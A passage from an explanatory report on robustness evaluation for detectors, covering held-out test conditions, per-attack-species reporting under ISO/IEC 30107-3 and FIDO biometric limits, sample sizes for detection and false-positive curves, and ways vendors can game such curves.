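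### Held-out conditions and their replacement

The evaluator should choose the held-out conditions before development starts and hide them from the developers. These conditions should differ in kind from the development conditions. If the developers work with three paraphrasing programs, a fourth mainly tests whether the detector has overfitted to those three, while back-translation tests whether it can handle a different way of rewriting.

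With only a few held-out conditions, a team can detect only severe overfitting. Suppose detection rates vary between conditions with a standard deviation of 6 points, and a team has six development conditions and two held-out ones. Even without overfitting, the difference between the average development and held-out rates has a standard deviation of 6 × √(1/6 + 1/2), or about 5 points. A gap of 5 points could easily be chance, and only a gap of about 10 would be strong evidence of overfitting.

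Once developers have acted on a held-out condition's result, even without seeing the items, the evaluator should move that condition to the development list and replace it with a new condition, not just new items from the same one.

Replacing the held-out conditions makes progress harder to follow, since a fall in the results may only mean that the new conditions are harder. To check, the evaluator can also run the old version of the detector on the new conditions. If both versions do badly there, the conditions are hard. If the new version beats the old one on the familiar conditions but not on the new ones, its improvement may be limited to what the developers worked on.

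### Biometric testing by type of attack

The international biometrics standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 already requires separate results for different kinds of fake. It covers detectors of presentation attacks, in which someone tries to fool a sensor with, for example, a fake fingerprint. It groups fakes into species by production method, so fake fingerprints made in the same way from the same material belong to one species even if they copy different people's fingers.

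*ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), an entry in the Czech product standards database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, gives the standard's requirements in English. Evaluators have to report the share of attacks the detector misses for each species of attack, and separately the share of genuine users it wrongly flags. The standard also recommends using the most successful species to describe how well a detector resists attackers of a given ability. Reporting only an average of missed attacks and wrongly flagged users does not conform.

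The standard's introduction (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains why species need separate ratings, using an example similar to the earlier comparison of detectors X and Y. One system detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an overall rate of 90%, while another detects 85% of attacks from each species. The first is less secure unless something else prevents attackers from using the tenth species.

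ISO/IEC also warns that error rates for one set of species may not apply to another. A tester could define tens of thousands of fingerprint species by varying properties like material, thickness and moisture, and even hundreds of thousands of trials would not show how the detector handles a new material. Another laboratory may also be unable to reproduce the rates, because a more skilled tester can make better fakes. Reporting each species separately avoids a misleading average, but the list of species will still be incomplete.

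The standard allows evaluators to summarise a detector with a combined number: the share of genuine users it flags when its threshold is set to miss a fixed share of attacks, such as 5%. If evaluators set that threshold using the attacks in the test, it is not frozen.

For complete systems that verify a person's identity, the standard even requires evaluators to report the sum of two error rates, the share of impostor attacks accepted and the share of genuine users rejected. In one illustration, a system set to one threshold accepts no attacks but rejects 65% of genuine users, for a sum of 65%. At another threshold, it accepts 41% of attacks and rejects 1% of genuine users, for a sum of 42%. The second setting has the better sum, but few banks would want a system that accepts so many attacks. Evaluators must also report the two rates separately, which lets readers see how many attacks each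 setting accepts.

### Deciding with floors

A buyer can use the curves to decide by setting a minimum detection rate and a maximum false positive rate for each condition, up to the highest severity that matters. Suppose the university requires the detector to catch at least 50% of mildly paraphrased essays and to flag at most 3% of human essays lightly edited with a grammar checker. The invented detector catches 37% and flags 9%, so it fails both requirements. Its high detection rate on grammar-checked essays does not offset either failure, although it could in a weighted sum.

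The curves also show how far the detector is from passing. When paraphrasing lowers the targets' average score by s, the detection rate is Φ(0.67 − s), which stays above 50% until s reaches 0.67. The false-positive rate stays below 3% until the grammar checker adds about 0.45 to scores. The mild setting shifts scores by 1, which exceeds both limits. The university can ask whether its students' typical edits are within these limits.

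A detector that falls below the floor in one condition may still be useful in others. Vinaykumar and Kamasani advise search teams not to rely on a detector as their main method in conditions where it finds almost nobody. When the detector marks nobody in an image, the operator can't tell whether it has missed someone. A drone can measure the light around it, so the system could warn the operator when it is too dark for the detector. A university can similarly exclude very short essays from detection, but it usually can't tell whether someone has paraphrased an essay.

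The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024) set separate limits for different kinds of error when certifying fingerprint, face and other biometric systems. The vendor sets the threshold, which stays fixed during the test. At one level of certification, the system must accept the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases and reject the right person in fewer than 7 in 100. The upper end of an 80% confidence interval, not just the measured rate, has to be below the limit.

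Judging a detector by the lower end of an interval around its measured detection rate makes it harder to pass by luck. Suppose a detector needs a 60% detection rate in some condition, its true rate is 55%, and the test uses 100 targets. If the measured rate only has to reach 60%, the detector has about an 18% chance of passing. If the lower end of an 80% interval has to reach 60%, the detector must catch at least 67 of the 100 targets, and its chance of passing falls to about 1%.

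With this protection, good detectors often fail when the test is small. A detector with a true rate of 65% in each of four conditions would pass all four only about 2% of the time with 100 targets per condition, but about 92% of the time with 1,000. Vendors of good detectors therefore have a reason to pay for larger tests. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim for error rates well below the limits, because results vary between tests.

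Limits can be stricter for some conditions than for others, and evaluators may need to revise them. In 2018, a draft of the FIDO rules required the success rate of attacks to be below 50% for every kind of fake and below 20% for most kinds. A product could therefore have passed even if one kind fooled it almost half the time. The FIDO Alliance changed the limit to 7% in 2020, and in 2021 it introduced two levels with limits of 15% and 7%.

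Separate pass marks can also show which of two problems is more common on the market. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes a test of systems that check whether a real person is in front of the camera. The organisers set a pass mark for each metric in advance. Of twelve systems that required no action from the user, eight met at least the minimum standard for accepting genuine users, but only one met the minimum for detecting attacks. A buyer who saw only the first result would think most of these systems were acceptable.

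### How many items the curves need

Every point on a curve needs enough items of its own. For a true rate p and n independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 targets and a detection rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 points. An evaluator can therefore tell 90% from 70%, but not from 87%. To halve the margin, the evaluator needs four times as many targets.

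False-positive rates need more items because the rates that matter are so small. Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a point takes

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,500

benign items for each condition and severity. With 100 benign items, a detector whose true false-positive rate is 1% has about a 37% chance of flagging none, so an evaluator could easily report a rate of zero.

The small table for the invented detector has five rows, each based on 1,500 benign essays, for a total of about 7,500 scores. A test as broad as *LIBERO-MOR*, with 22 conditions at three severities, would need about 100,000. The evaluator can apply every alteration to the same 1,500 essays rather than collect new ones for each condition. This also makes the estimated differences between conditions more precise, since all conditions share the same easy and hard essays. But if those essays are unrepresentative, every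 curve will be wrong in the same way.

The work required for testing varies widely between fields. A computer can paraphrase and score thousands of essays overnight, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran their whole drone audit on one consumer graphics card. *LIBERO-MOR* required 93,800 simulated runs for seven models. In fingerprint testing, someone has to make the fakes and press them onto a sensor, and the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of species of fake.

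An evaluator with a small budget can save items by stopping early when the result is clear. If a detector catches 10 of the first 100 targets and the floor is 60%, testing another 900 is unnecessary. The evaluator should set the stopping rule before the test, because testing until the result looks good will pass too many detectors. Testing three important conditions well is also better than testing twenty with too few items to tell whether the detector passes.

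More curves also mean more misleading points. Among 66 rates with 95% intervals, about three will miss the true rate by chance. One strange dip in a curve is therefore a reason to repeat that test before deciding whether to redesign the detector.

### How curves can be gamed

A vendor can leave out high severity levels as well as hard conditions. Under the mildest motion blur in *LIBERO-MOR*, the robot models OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and TBD-VLA kept 61%, 67% and about 68% of their ordinary success. Under the strongest blur, they kept 2%, 0.5% and about 68%. A test that stopped at the mildest level would have made the three look similarly robust. An outside body can reduce this problem by setting the conditions and the range of severities before anyone runs the test.

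Even a complete test can give a false impression if the vendor plots only some of the results. Suppose two detectors are equally good in 22 conditions, and each measured rate has a standard error of 3 points. If the vendor of one detector plots only the four conditions that favour it most, it will appear to lead by about 6 points on average. *LIBERO-MOR* plots severity curves for four of its 22 conditions and states that they were chosen to show different patterns. The four curves are reasonable illustrations, but readers should not take them as typical. A vendor should publish the rates for every declared condition, including those that do not fit in the main chart.

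People who want a ranking may also turn the curves back into a single number by calculating the area under each one. For the invented detector under paraphrasing, suppose the evaluator places the unaltered, mild and severe rates at equal distances along the axis and joins them with straight lines. Divided by the length of the axis, the area is

(D₀ + 2D₁ + D₂) / 4,

or 40%. This is a weighted mean, in which a point gained under mild paraphrasing counts twice as much as a point under severe paraphrasing. A developer can also raise it by improving detection of unaltered essays, without making the detector any more robust.

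The spacing of the severities also changes the weights. If the evaluator spaces them by the percentage of text changed, with mild paraphrasing at 10% and severe paraphrasing at 50%, the same three detection rates give an area of 30%. The area also ignores false positives unless the evaluator includes the second curve. With equal spacing, the area for the grammar checker is 91%, even though the detector flags more than a third of human essays when writers use the checker heavily.
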